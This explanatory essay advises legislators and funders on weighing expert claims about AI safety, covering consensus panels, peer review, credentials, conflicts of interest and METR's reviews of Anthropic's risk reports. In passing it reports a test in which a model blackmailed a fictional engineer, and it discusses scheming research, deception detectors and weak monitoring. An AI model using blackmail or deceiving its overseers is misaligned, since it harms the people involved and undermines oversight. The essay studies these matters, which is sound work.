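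A team of more than 30 people writes the International AI Safety Report. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and then a combined draft goes to three groups: a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The company reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The writers consider the comments but have full discretion over which to use and what the report says. Yoshua Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it.

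More than 100 experts contributed to the report, but according to a disclaimer at the front, it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual involved, including Bengio. A legislator who finds a scientist's name on the list of contributors therefore can't tell whether that scientist agrees with a particular passage.

The executive summary gives a range of possibilities for open questions. For example, Bengio and colleagues say AI progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically up to 2030. They also distinguish harms with real-world evidence from those that are more uncertain. The adviser can learn from the summary that a question is open, but not how many contributors favour each answer or why they differ.

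The adviser also needs to avoid counting the same people twice. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) lists the 2025 edition's authors, and comparing that list with the 2026 contributors gives a rough measure of the overlap. Of the 24 people in the 2026 writing group, 12 were also authors in 2025, as were 23 of the 24 senior advisers. Bengio and four of those advisers also co-wrote a 2024 *Science* article about managing extreme risks from AI. Such overlap is normal in a small field and gives the series continuity, but it means that agreement between the two editions is not confirmation by a separate panel.

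Similarly, if the adviser has read the main studies and heard their authors, a panel's summary of those studies is new evidence only to the extent that the panel checked them, found others or noticed something he missed. Barnett describes a similar case, in which a student asks three reliable friends for their answers and adopts the most popular one. She may be more reliable than any of them, but her answer adds nothing for someone who has already heard all three. For an adviser who has read none of the studies, the panel's report is a much better starting point than two scientists chosen by a committee.

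### Should NeurIPS organise a consensus?

In October 2025, Bommasani proposed that NeurIPS, a conference that more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, be given the job of forming a consensus. Bommasani helped write the report and regards it as the best available synthesis of the evidence, but says its main purpose is to gather evidence and identify existing consensus. Under the proposal, NeurIPS would try to create agreement where there is none.

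The model for assessing expert agreement is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. Its authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement through discussion rather than voting. When they can't agree, they use standard terms for likelihood, and they can describe alternative interpretations and attach dissenting comments. Governments review the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the science.

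Bommasani suggests trying this on a small scale. NeurIPS could set up a standing working group, invite papers that examine conflicting evidence, and hold debates on disputed questions, with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. The proposal gives two example questions that both matter for the adviser's bill: which safety tests are good enough for a law to require, and which AI systems a law should cover. On the second question, some researchers want to use the computing power that went into training a system, others think this is a poor guide to risk, and others would use it only alongside better measures. A vote for or against computing thresholds would hide the third position, which might be the easiest for the other two groups to accept.

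Critics of the IPCC say that seeking consensus leads panels to focus on outcomes they can quantify, and so to play down extreme possibilities. Bommasani acknowledges this criticism and notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A panel could therefore agree on a moderate statement because nobody objects to it, while leaving out the possibility that some members consider most important. Members may also give in for the sake of unity. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, describes this pressure on expert committees in Norway and Sweden, whose reports often present a single agreed position and form the basis for legislation.

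Bommasani replies that a consensus process does not require agreement on everything. Researchers who disagree about the danger can still agree on how to measure it, or on which experiment would reduce their uncertainty. The IPCC's rules also allow a minority to record its view. This is a good answer for the full text but works less well for the summary, which is what busy legislators read, so the dissent needs to appear there too.

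Wright's argument also suggests how to choose the panel's members. Wright thinks independence is valuable because people who think for themselves and come from different backgrounds will raise more kinds of objection, which makes the group less likely to accept a false claim. Summerfield and colleagues' comparison between scheming research and the ape-language studies is one such objection. Independence alone does not make a group reliable, since two people who guess by tossing separate coins are independent but useless. Members who change their minds in response to a colleague's good argument are still thinking for themselves, so agreement after discussion can be strong evidence if the panel included people who were ready to object.

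Researchers' answers are more independent when they are surveyed before a debate, but their answers afterwards reflect more of the arguments. NeurIPS should publish both surveys, with the full spread of answers and the reasons people gave for changing their minds. The adviser, whose vote is in three weeks, can't wait for these surveys, but he can ask two contributors to the International AI Safety Report who disagree about scheming to mark the sentences they would have written differently.

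## Credentials and peer review

Before the adviser asks experts what they think, he has to decide who is one. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, offers a ranking that she thinks anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can apply. From lowest to highest, it runs:

1. laypeople;
2. people with a science degree, or a professional degree in a distant applied science;
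3. scientists with a PhD in another field;
4. scientists with a PhD in another field who have a relevant skill, such as a statistician judging the statistics;
5. scientists with a PhD in the field itself;
6. scientists who regularly publish peer-reviewed research in the field;
7. scientists whose findings other experts use in their own work;
8. leaders of the field, who have opened up major lines of research or developed standard methods, and who often hold its prizes and elected posts.

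A person's word should count for more at each step, and the increase is steepest over the last three.

Anderson also looks for signs of dishonesty, such as a conflict of interest, faked data, cherry-picked statistics or persistent misrepresentation of opponents. She then asks whether scientists are responsible, meaning willing to answer to other experts. They fail this test if they hide their data or methods, take a claim to the press before specialists have seen it, or promote crackpot theories on other subjects.

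Researchers also fail the test if they keep repeating a claim after a public refutation without responding to it. In Anderson's example, someone who denies evolution says that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier simply repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that this is no answer. Saying that two of the fossils were reptiles would have been false, but it would have been a reply. A researcher fails the same test by citing high interpretability scores as proof that autoencoders find real concepts without mentioning that random networks can score about as well.

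### When both experts are qualified

Credentials are a good way to separate experts from laypeople. Grundmann argues that when science is working properly, belonging to the scientific community is a reasonable sign of at least minimal expertise. He has less faith in using degrees, awards and citation counts to rank scientists, because they mostly reflect past achievements, and controversial papers attract many citations whether or not they are right. His example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that HIV causes AIDS.

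Both of the committee's scientists have doctorates and publications, so these credentials have a likelihood ratio of 1 and don't help the committee judge which scientist is right.

The same problem arises at the top of the field. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun has dismissed such fears. All three are on Anderson's top step, so the adviser can't use her ranking to decide whom to believe. She designed it for questions like climate change, on which experts largely agree, and she tells laypeople to suspend judgment until there is a consensus, which the adviser can't do.

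The three also won their prize for making neural networks learn, which is a different subject from how future AI systems will affect society. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) uses the title phrase to describe experts passing judgment on questions outside their field. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who promoted large doses of vitamin C as a cancer treatment.

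Trespassers are harder to identify in AI safety. Whether a model schemes is partly a question about how training shaped it, which machine-learning researchers study. But psychologists may know more about designing controlled experiments on behaviour, and philosophers have written more about what counts as deception. Ballantyne points out that many questions need skills from several fields, so a specialist in only one of those fields trespasses by answering alone. The adviser can split the claim into parts and ask each scientist what work they have done on each. For some parts, a statistician on Anderson's fourth step will be a better judge than a leader of the field.

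### Where safety findings appear

Anderson counts it against scientists if they do not submit their work to peer-reviewed journals. In AI safety this would count against people on both sides of most disputes. Anthropic published its best-known work on sparse autoencoders on its own website, along with its blackmail test, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its negative results in a blog post. How much checking a finding has had depends on where it appeared:

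- Conferences are the main outlet in machine learning. Several volunteers review each paper, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, recommends a decision. Workshops, which are smaller meetings attached to conferences, usually review papers more lightly.
- Preprint servers publish papers before review. Moderators check that a paper is on topic and looks like research, but nobody checks that it is correct.
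- A company's report usually goes through review by colleagues, who work for the same employer. Some companies also invite outside comments.
- Forums require no checking in advance, but specialists can reply in public within hours. Marks's exchange with the DeepMind researchers happened this way.

Conference reviewers rarely repeat an experiment. ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, expects reviewers to read the whole body of a paper but not necessarily its appendices, according to rules quoted in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). In safety research, the full instructions given to a model are often in an appendix.

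Kim and colleagues also mention an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which someone planted a flaw in a submission, and only one of 79 reviews identified it. The flaw may have been unusually subtle. In controlled trials that *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises, reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, and training the reviewers helped little.

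Non-specialists might still do best to trust only peer-reviewed work. In the forum post *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, someone who has reviewed papers for computer science conferences says this is the safest policy for laypeople because review removes the worst papers. A commenter replied that there is little evidence that peer review works, given how many published findings fail to replicate. The reviewer agreed that the real test is the criticism a study receives after publication. The history of sparse autoencoders supports this, since the most informative criticism came a year or more after the original results. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) argues that conferences sometimes accept and even highlight misleading work, and proposes an official track for critiques of published research.

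### The same papers, judged twice

In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees to measure how much acceptance depends on who reviews a paper. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the 2014 experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 one.

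| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Disagreement expected if committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee did not accept | 49% | 51% |

Some disagreement is unavoidable because many papers are borderline. When Beygelzimer and colleagues treated certain borderline decisions as agreement, the 2021 disagreement rate fell to 16%. But about half of the accepted papers would have been different with other reviewers. In 2021, a committee accepted 49% of the papers that the other committee accepted and 15% of those it didn't accept. Acceptance by one committee therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 3.3 as evidence that a second committee would accept the paper too. It could be much weaker evidence that the paper's claims are true.

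Committees also agreed less about the top papers. If NeurIPS had accepted only the papers recommended for its most prestigious presentations, one committee would have chosen 29 papers and the other 25, with just three in common.

Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 reviewers' scores with later citations. The scores didn't predict citations for accepted papers, but they did for rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They conclude that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations measure influence rather than truth, so this is only indirect evidence about which papers were right.

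Grant reviewers can also disagree about the same proposal. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. On average, two ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of two different applications. Because all 25 had eventually won funding, the study shows that reviewers struggle to rank strong proposals but doesn't test whether they can identify bad ones.

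### More papers and AI reviewers

Submissions have grown sharply since these experiments. Kim and colleagues report that ICML received 24,661 in 2026, up from 6,538 in 2023. Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), who organised an interpretability workshop, report in *An analysis of AI generated content* that its submissions rose from 143 to 801 in two years.

It is not clear that this has made decisions more arbitrary. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public scores from ICLR, another large conference, to estimate how often a second committee would have reached a different decision. The estimates were 20% to 25% for 2017 to 2025, with no robust trend. Huang checked the method against the 2021 experiment and found that it somewhat underestimated disagreement, so the true rate may be higher. The estimates also stop before the busiest year.

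According to ICLR (2026), many submissions that year cited papers that did not exist. Someone also exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the identities of authors and reviewers, which led to threats and pressure on reviewers to change their scores. The conference organisers restored the earlier scores and assigned a new area chair to each paper.

Many reviewers now use AI. Kim and colleagues ran a randomised experiment at ICML 2026 in which some reviewers were allowed to use it to understand papers and polish their writing, and others were banned from using it. The two policies led to almost the same acceptance rates, 26.5% and 27.0%. This is weak evidence about the effect of AI itself, because 22.5% of survey respondents who had reviewed under the ban admitted breaking it.

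AI-written reviews may favour AI-written papers. At the interpretability workshop, a detector classified 17% of the 2026 reviews as entirely AI-written. Among 24 heavily AI-written papers that received both AI-written and other reviews, scores averaged 1.38 points higher in the AI-written reviews. The sample is small, and the result depends on the detector being right.

Purpose-built systems look more useful. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at the AAAI conference that produced one AI review for each of 22,977 papers, for less than $1 per paper. Respondents to a voluntary survey preferred the AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. Of the committee members who responded, 47% thought the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, but 49% thought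 it had missed points a person would probably have caught. The AI reviews also made too much of minor faults.

The grant-maker could afford such a review of every paper her $20 million proposal relies on. She should treat the result as a list of possible errors and ask both researchers which ones matter. Running the same model ten times would mostly produce the same mistakes.

### What a panel can do for a funder

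A funder's panel is likely to be best at rejecting weak proposals. Its ranking of the strong ones will depend heavily on who is on it, especially if the funder has money for only one proposal in 30, which is about as selective as NeurIPS is with its top presentations. The funder would do better to have the panel draw up a shortlist, then choose from it by other means, such as small grants for preliminary tests.

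Adding reviewers helps up to a point. In 2021 the two NeurIPS committees' average scores before discussion had a correlation of about 0.58, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Huang finds that the usual number of reviewers was four. If reviewers' errors are independent, the correlation between two panels of eight would be:

(2 × 0.58) ÷ (1 + 0.58) ≈ 0.73

If two committees each had 16 reviewers per paper, the correlation between their average scores would be about 0.84. But larger committees only remove disagreements due to chance. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by counting their references would agree and still be wrong.

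ICLR, in explaining its 2027 submission rules, distinguishes a paper's correctness, which is mostly objective but can take a huge amount of work to verify, from its significance, which is a matter of taste. A single overall score mixes the two, so a grant-maker could ask her panel to score them separately. She could also pay a specialist to spend a week rerunning the main experiment. She would probably learn more from that than from several extra opinions about whether the work is exciting.

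### How courts screen experts

Judges also have to assess experts in fields they haven't studied. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to admit the result of an early lie detector test based on blood pressure because the method had not gained general acceptance among specialists.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) replaced this rule in federal courts, though some states still use it. Judges now consider several things about an expert's method:

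- whether anyone can test it, and has;
- whether it has been through peer review and publication;
- how often it gives wrong answers, and whether there are standards for using it;
- whether specialists widely accept it.

None of these is decisive, and the judge is supposed to assess the method rather than the conclusion. If the method is valid but the evidence is weak, the other side can challenge that evidence through cross-examination and by presenting its own.

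Sparse autoencoders show why the change from *Frye* to *Daubert* was sensible. In mid-2024 they were popular enough that they might have passed the *Frye* test of general acceptance. Under *Daubert*, a judge could also have asked how often they gave wrong results, and nobody had a good answer for the uses that mattered to safety.

Error rates are easy to misread. Suppose a deception detector catches 90% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and one answer in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 100,000 answers, it will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999, so only about 8% of its alarms will be real. A legislator who hears "90% accurate" might expect most of them to be real.

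Many judges have trouble with the scientific concepts used to assess expert evidence. In *Asking the Gatekeepers*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) surveyed state judges and found that they overwhelmingly supported screening such evidence. But only 4% clearly understood error rates, and 5% clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to being proved wrong. CSAFE (2025), a US research centre for forensic statistics, found that judges still underestimate the error rates of most forensic methods, though much less than lawyers and laypeople do.

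*Daubert* seems to have made judges more careful. Krafka, Dunn and colleagues (2002), in *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony*, found that federal judges were more likely in 1998 than in 1991 to examine expert evidence before a trial and to limit or exclude it. But they also reviewed studies of published rulings, which suggest that judges still relied more on general acceptance than on the newer criteria. A legislator who writes similar criteria into a bill on AI testing should therefore also pay for someone who can apply them. The bill should also require developers to report error rates as counts of right and wrong answers.

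### Talking with specialists

The person who applies the criteria does not have to be a researcher. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss it fluently with people who do. People acquire interactional expertise by talking with specialists over a long period.

Collins had spent decades studying physicists who search for gravitational waves, and in 2006 he tested his own interactional expertise. He answered a set of technical questions about their work, and nine specialists compared his answers with those of a real physicist. Seven couldn't tell which was which, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

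A good programme officer at a foundation knows which baseline a proposal should have included, notices when a researcher avoids a question, and can tell a routine objection from a serious one. She is therefore far better than her board at judging whether a reply to a criticism is adequate. A former researcher has an advantage at first, but may fall behind after a few years away from research.

A whole community can talk fluently about something that is wrong. Collins's test could not reveal this because his judges were checking whether he talked like a physicist. An officer who learned interpretability in 2023 from people who built sparse autoencoders would probably have learned to speak of "features" as a model's real concepts.

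An adviser to a foundation should spend time with a method's critics as well as its supporters. To check that she has, the foundation can ask her to write the best case for each side of a dispute, without saying which she favours, and send each version to a researcher on that side. If the sceptic finds mistakes in the sceptical case and the enthusiast finds none in the favourable one, she has probably been talking mostly to enthusiasts.

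## Interests and independence

A well-qualified, sincere expert can still lean towards the answer that suits them. Suppose the adviser learns that the scientist who sees a danger runs a charity that raises money to prevent it, and that the other scientist consults for a company the bill would regulate. Neither fact shows that either scientist is lying or wrong, but the adviser has to decide how much less to trust each of them.

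### How an interest weakens testimony

Goldman cites drug research in which 38% of studies with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions about the drug, compared with 5% of studies funded by drug companies. A 2017 Cochrane review, which pooled many such comparisons, found a smaller difference. Studies sponsored by manufacturers were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions, and the usual checks for flaws in study design did not explain the difference.

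A company can produce this difference without falsifying anything, by comparing its drug with a weak rival, measuring the outcomes on which the drug does best, describing an unclear result favorably, or leaving a disappointing study unpublished. Some of the difference may not be bias, since companies may mostly fund studies of drugs they already expect to do well.

A simplified example shows how much such a bias can matter. Suppose 38% of drugs deserve an unfavourable verdict and the verdicts of nonprofit-funded studies are always correct. Company-funded studies test similar drugs and never give a good drug an unfavourable verdict, but only 5% of their verdicts are unfavourable. They therefore identify 5 of every 38 bad drugs, or 13%, and give the other 87% a favourable verdict. Since all the good drugs get a favourable verdict too, that verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.87, or about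 1.15. It raises the probability that the drug is good from 62% to 65%, even if every sentence in the study is true.

AI developers make similar choices about which tests to run on a model, what to compare it with and which results to publish.

### When every expert has a stake

*Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, by the philosopher Alexander Guerrero, describes "strategic expertise contexts", in which both sides know that one of them is the expert, and the expert's interests differ enough from the listener's to give some reason for caution. One of his examples is a scientist who wants a grant, so a grant-maker is in the listener's position with every applicant. Guerrero thinks other writers on expertise, including Goldman and Anderson, understate the problem of differing interests.

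Philosophers who study testimony often start from cases where the speaker has no reason to mislead, such as a stranger giving directions. Guerrero argues that their conclusions don't apply to experts who have a stake in the answer. A listener may be entitled to believe the stranger without checking, but she needs some independent reason to trust such an expert.

The usual remedy is to make experts disclose their interests. Listeners should completely ignore a statement that an expert makes only because someone is paying for it, but most cases are less clear. Experts also care about their reputations, their influence and whether people share their views, so nearly all of them have something to disclose. The sceptic, for example, may have a rival method to promote, or may have become well known for debunking other people's. Disclosure also often adds nothing new, since the grant-maker already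 knows that the first researcher wants $20 million.

Guerrero also recommends looking at an expert's record of integrity. Beyond the signs of dishonesty that Anderson lists, he would ask whether the expert has claimed authority outside their field, lent their name to unreliable people or organisations, or given paid opinions that conflict with what they said elsewhere. A non-specialist can sometimes check for such conflicts by searching for the expert's earlier statements.

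Agreement between experts is stronger evidence when they have different incentives. If the charity's scientist and the company's consultant both say that a model had only two options in a test, the adviser can be fairly confident that it did.

A funder can sometimes change the incentives instead. Before 2000, many people feared that computers would fail when the date changed. Guerrero mentions that the officials responsible for preparing a Chinese airline's computers were on one of its planes at midnight, so their own safety depended on their work. The grant-maker could make the final payment for the detection tool depend on how well it detects deceptions written by another group. This only works if she chooses the right target, because the team will try to raise whatever score it is paid for.

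### The claim that the black box was open

In 2023, the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President and the UK's House of Lords that AI models were no longer black boxes. The firm wrote that supporters of safety rules often mention that nobody can follow a model's reasoning, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It added that this ensured the integrity of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. It did not say what the advancements were. The firm invests in AI companies, so it could lose money if governments restricted them.

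In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares quote the response of Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind: "almost any researcher in machine learning should have known that this statement was false". They also cite Leo Gao, who did early work on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI and said in 2024 that it was accurate to say that people don't understand how neural networks work. They report that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all made similar admissions.

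The statement's signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta; the economist Tyler Cowen; and the programmer John Carmack, who runs an AI start-up. Carmack later said that he "hadn't proofread" it and that the claim was "clearly incorrect", though he didn't care much about the issue. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, had repeated the claim at a US Senate forum. When people pressed him, he acknowledged that it wasn't true. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, neither the firm nor any of the signatories has corrected the record with either government.

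The signatures made the claim look endorsed by experts. But Carmack had not checked this sentence, so his signature was no evidence for it. Some others may have signed because they agreed with the firm's general position on regulation. LeCun's employer released its models for anyone to download, so it shared the firm's interest in keeping open-source models free of restrictions.

In 2023, an official with no technical training could have caught the error by asking the firm to name the advancement, then asking the researchers behind it whether they had solved the problem.

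Yudkowsky and Soares have interests too. They campaign against building more powerful AI, and their case is stronger if nobody understands the current systems. Readers can check the quotations, which come from named people who could object. Yudkowsky and Soares's guess that interpretability is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to where it needs to be deserves much less weight.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, put some of the blame on interpretability researchers. When Anthropic published its work on Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, he wrote that the company's publicity exaggerated what its methods could do and seemed to have contributed to the false claim. He also suspected that "safety washing", or doing research to look responsible, explained some of Anthropic's recent interpretability work.

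Others replied that Anthropic had clearly said much remained to be done, and that the venture capital firm was misleading governments rather than repeating an honest misunderstanding. Casper accepted that these points were basically fair, but still thought that broad statements, such as that sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models, encouraged the misconception.

The dates support the reply, because the firm made its claim in 2023 and the 2024 publicity cannot have caused it. Anthropic's 2023 paper was about a model with a single layer, so nobody who had read it could have mistaken it for a general solution. Casper's warning is more relevant to people who see only the headlines. Laboratories benefit from exciting headlines, and a legislator may never read a paper's list of limitations.

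### Statements against interest

Carmack's admission is strong evidence that the claim was false, because making it was embarrassing and brought him no obvious benefit. A statement that harms the speaker's interests is usually stronger evidence than one that serves them, because the speaker has less reason to make it if it is false.

Suppose a team has built a deception detector. If the detector works, the team will report success 98% of the time. If it doesn't, the team will still report success 80% of the time, perhaps by choosing an easy test. A report of success is therefore about 1.2 times as likely if the detector works, and it raises the probability that the detector works from 50% to 55%. A report of failure is ten times as likely if the detector doesn't work (20% compared with 2%), and it lowers the probability from 50% to about 9%.

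Google DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders are worth taking seriously partly because the team had invested heavily in the method. The grant-maker could ask both researchers for the worst result they have had with the methods they favour. If either says there isn't one, she may have reason to trust that researcher's claims about the method less.

People's interests are easy to misjudge. Funders don't pay researchers to work on solved problems, so an interpretability researcher benefits most when people think that the field is making progress but has a long way to go, which is roughly what most such researchers say. They would have more to lose by saying that the field was getting nowhere. Nanda's denial may therefore serve his interests, even though his field would seem more impressive if it had solved the problem.

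Companies also have mixed interests. Anthropic risked alarming customers and legislators when it reported that its model blackmailed a fictional engineer. But the company presents itself as unusually careful, and publishing alarming tests fits that image. A frightening result can also make a product seem powerful. The report was therefore only partly against the company's interest, so the adviser should give it less extra weight than Carmack's admission.

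### Who gains from alarm

Safety groups have interests of their own. A charity that warns about AI can raise more money after an alarming experiment, and a researcher whose demonstration makes the news may get the next grant more easily. These incentives become stronger as philanthropic funding for AI safety grows. Most people in such groups probably believe what they say, as do many scientists who work for drug companies, but sincere people can still be influenced by incentives. A group that expects to find scheming may publish only its most alarming scenario.

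Sceptics can profit as well. A consultant may get more work from developers by calling the dangers of AI exaggerated, a commentator can attract readers by mocking those dangers, and a company such as Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, benefits if people think neural networks can be understood.

The adviser should therefore pay particular attention when a safety group publishes something reassuring or a developer publishes something worrying. As a small example, Yudkowsky and Soares warmly praise a demonstration by the research group Transluce, even though it showed some progress on a problem that Yudkowsky considers nearly hopeless at the current pace. Transluce investigated why a model said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9 and found that parts of the network associated with dates and Bible verses were active. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model answered correctly.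 The praise counts for less, however, because Yudkowsky and Soares say the researchers are their friends or acquaintances.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's safety claims

When a company assesses the safety of its own products, an outside reviewer may be able to correct for the company's interests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. The report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of part of the assessment. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed two parts of the report on very different terms.

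In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered whether the models might cause serious harm by pursuing aims that nobody intended. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about the danger of AI speeding up AI research. On the same day, it published a fuller study of that speed-up, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

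| | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal version of the report | The private report, extensive internal data and staff interviews |
| What Anthropic could do | Veto the review or remove any part of it | Remove any non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the speed-up |
| METR's conclusion | Risk probably low, but the report is far from adequate for ruling out misalignment | Risk low, but the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold |

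Anthropic had more power over the October review but removed more from the November assessment. METR had seen much more by November, which helps explain the larger removals. A veto is still worse for readers than removals, even if the company never uses it. If a company can stop a review from appearing, the public may see only the favourable ones, much as doctors may never see a drug company's disappointing trials.

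In October, Jurkovic and colleagues judged the risk to be low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have been too confident in the monitoring.

The November study took METR eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised the staff. Scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark were rising at 1.9 times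 the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could accelerate other developers. That may be a good safety reason, but a company protecting its trade secrets could say the same, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered. The terms did let METR disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and say whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where they are relying on METR's word.

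In September, before these reviews appeared, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that private judgment was a poor basis for safety standards. The science of losing control of AI is still young, and companies do not yet make standard claims that an auditor could simply verify. Other specialists can find mistakes in evidence only if they can see it. METR and Anthropic researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of the redacted material, so a second outside opinion would have been especially useful.

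### A true statement that left something out

An outside reader can point out uncertainty that a company's public statement omits, as a case involving Anthropic shows. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, the company gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

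METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public sentence matched its best guess, so it would be unfair to call it a lie, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how uncertain the company was. A legislator would probably have concluded that the figure was well below 2.

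METR had found a similar problem in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. In that report, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the report.

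### How independent is METR?

All three times, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but criticised the company's argument for that conclusion. How much weight that agreement deserves depends partly on METR's own interests. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. The essay appeared in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised outside evaluators ongoing access and compared them with the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

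Gyges first cites METR's own disclosure that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works in a shared research centre that hosts some staff from AI laboratories. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

The essay also questions METR's finances. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its reviews but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. It recently received $10 million from a programme funded by Coefficient Giving at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money Coefficient Giving gave to RAND to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

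Gyges's remaining objections are that METR has only about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, which a bank cannot do with its regulator.

Thirty-five people cannot watch everything Anthropic does, but a few can investigate a narrow question such as how fast its models are improving. The chain of grants shows only that influence is possible. The social ties are more worrying, because METR acknowledges them and friendship can soften a judgment without anyone noticing. The most serious objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement, although METR could tell the public if it did.

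The reviews that followed suggest that METR has some real independence. METR wrote that Anthropic's report was far from adequate and that Anthropic's models might already have crossed a warning threshold, which an organisation that wanted to please Anthropic would have been unlikely to write. The reviews don't show that METR was as tough as a reviewer with no ties to Anthropic would have been, and the redactions make that hard to check. METR also has an interest in finding problems, since an evaluator that never found any would have trouble justifying its existence.

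Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The company has also engaged SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and is in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team works in Anthropic's offices with Anthropic's equipment. This gives METR better access but makes it depend on the company's cooperation. In the same article, Hugging Face's head of policy says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Her advice is sensible, but her employer may soon be one of the evaluators.

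The adviser could apply these lessons by drafting the bill so that a public body chooses the reviewer and collects the fee from the developer. The company then couldn't pick a friendly reviewer or dismiss a hostile one. The bill could also forbid vetoes and require reviewers to say whether their conclusions depend on redacted evidence. The public body could then read that evidence itself or show it to a second reviewer.

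### Who brings research to regulators?

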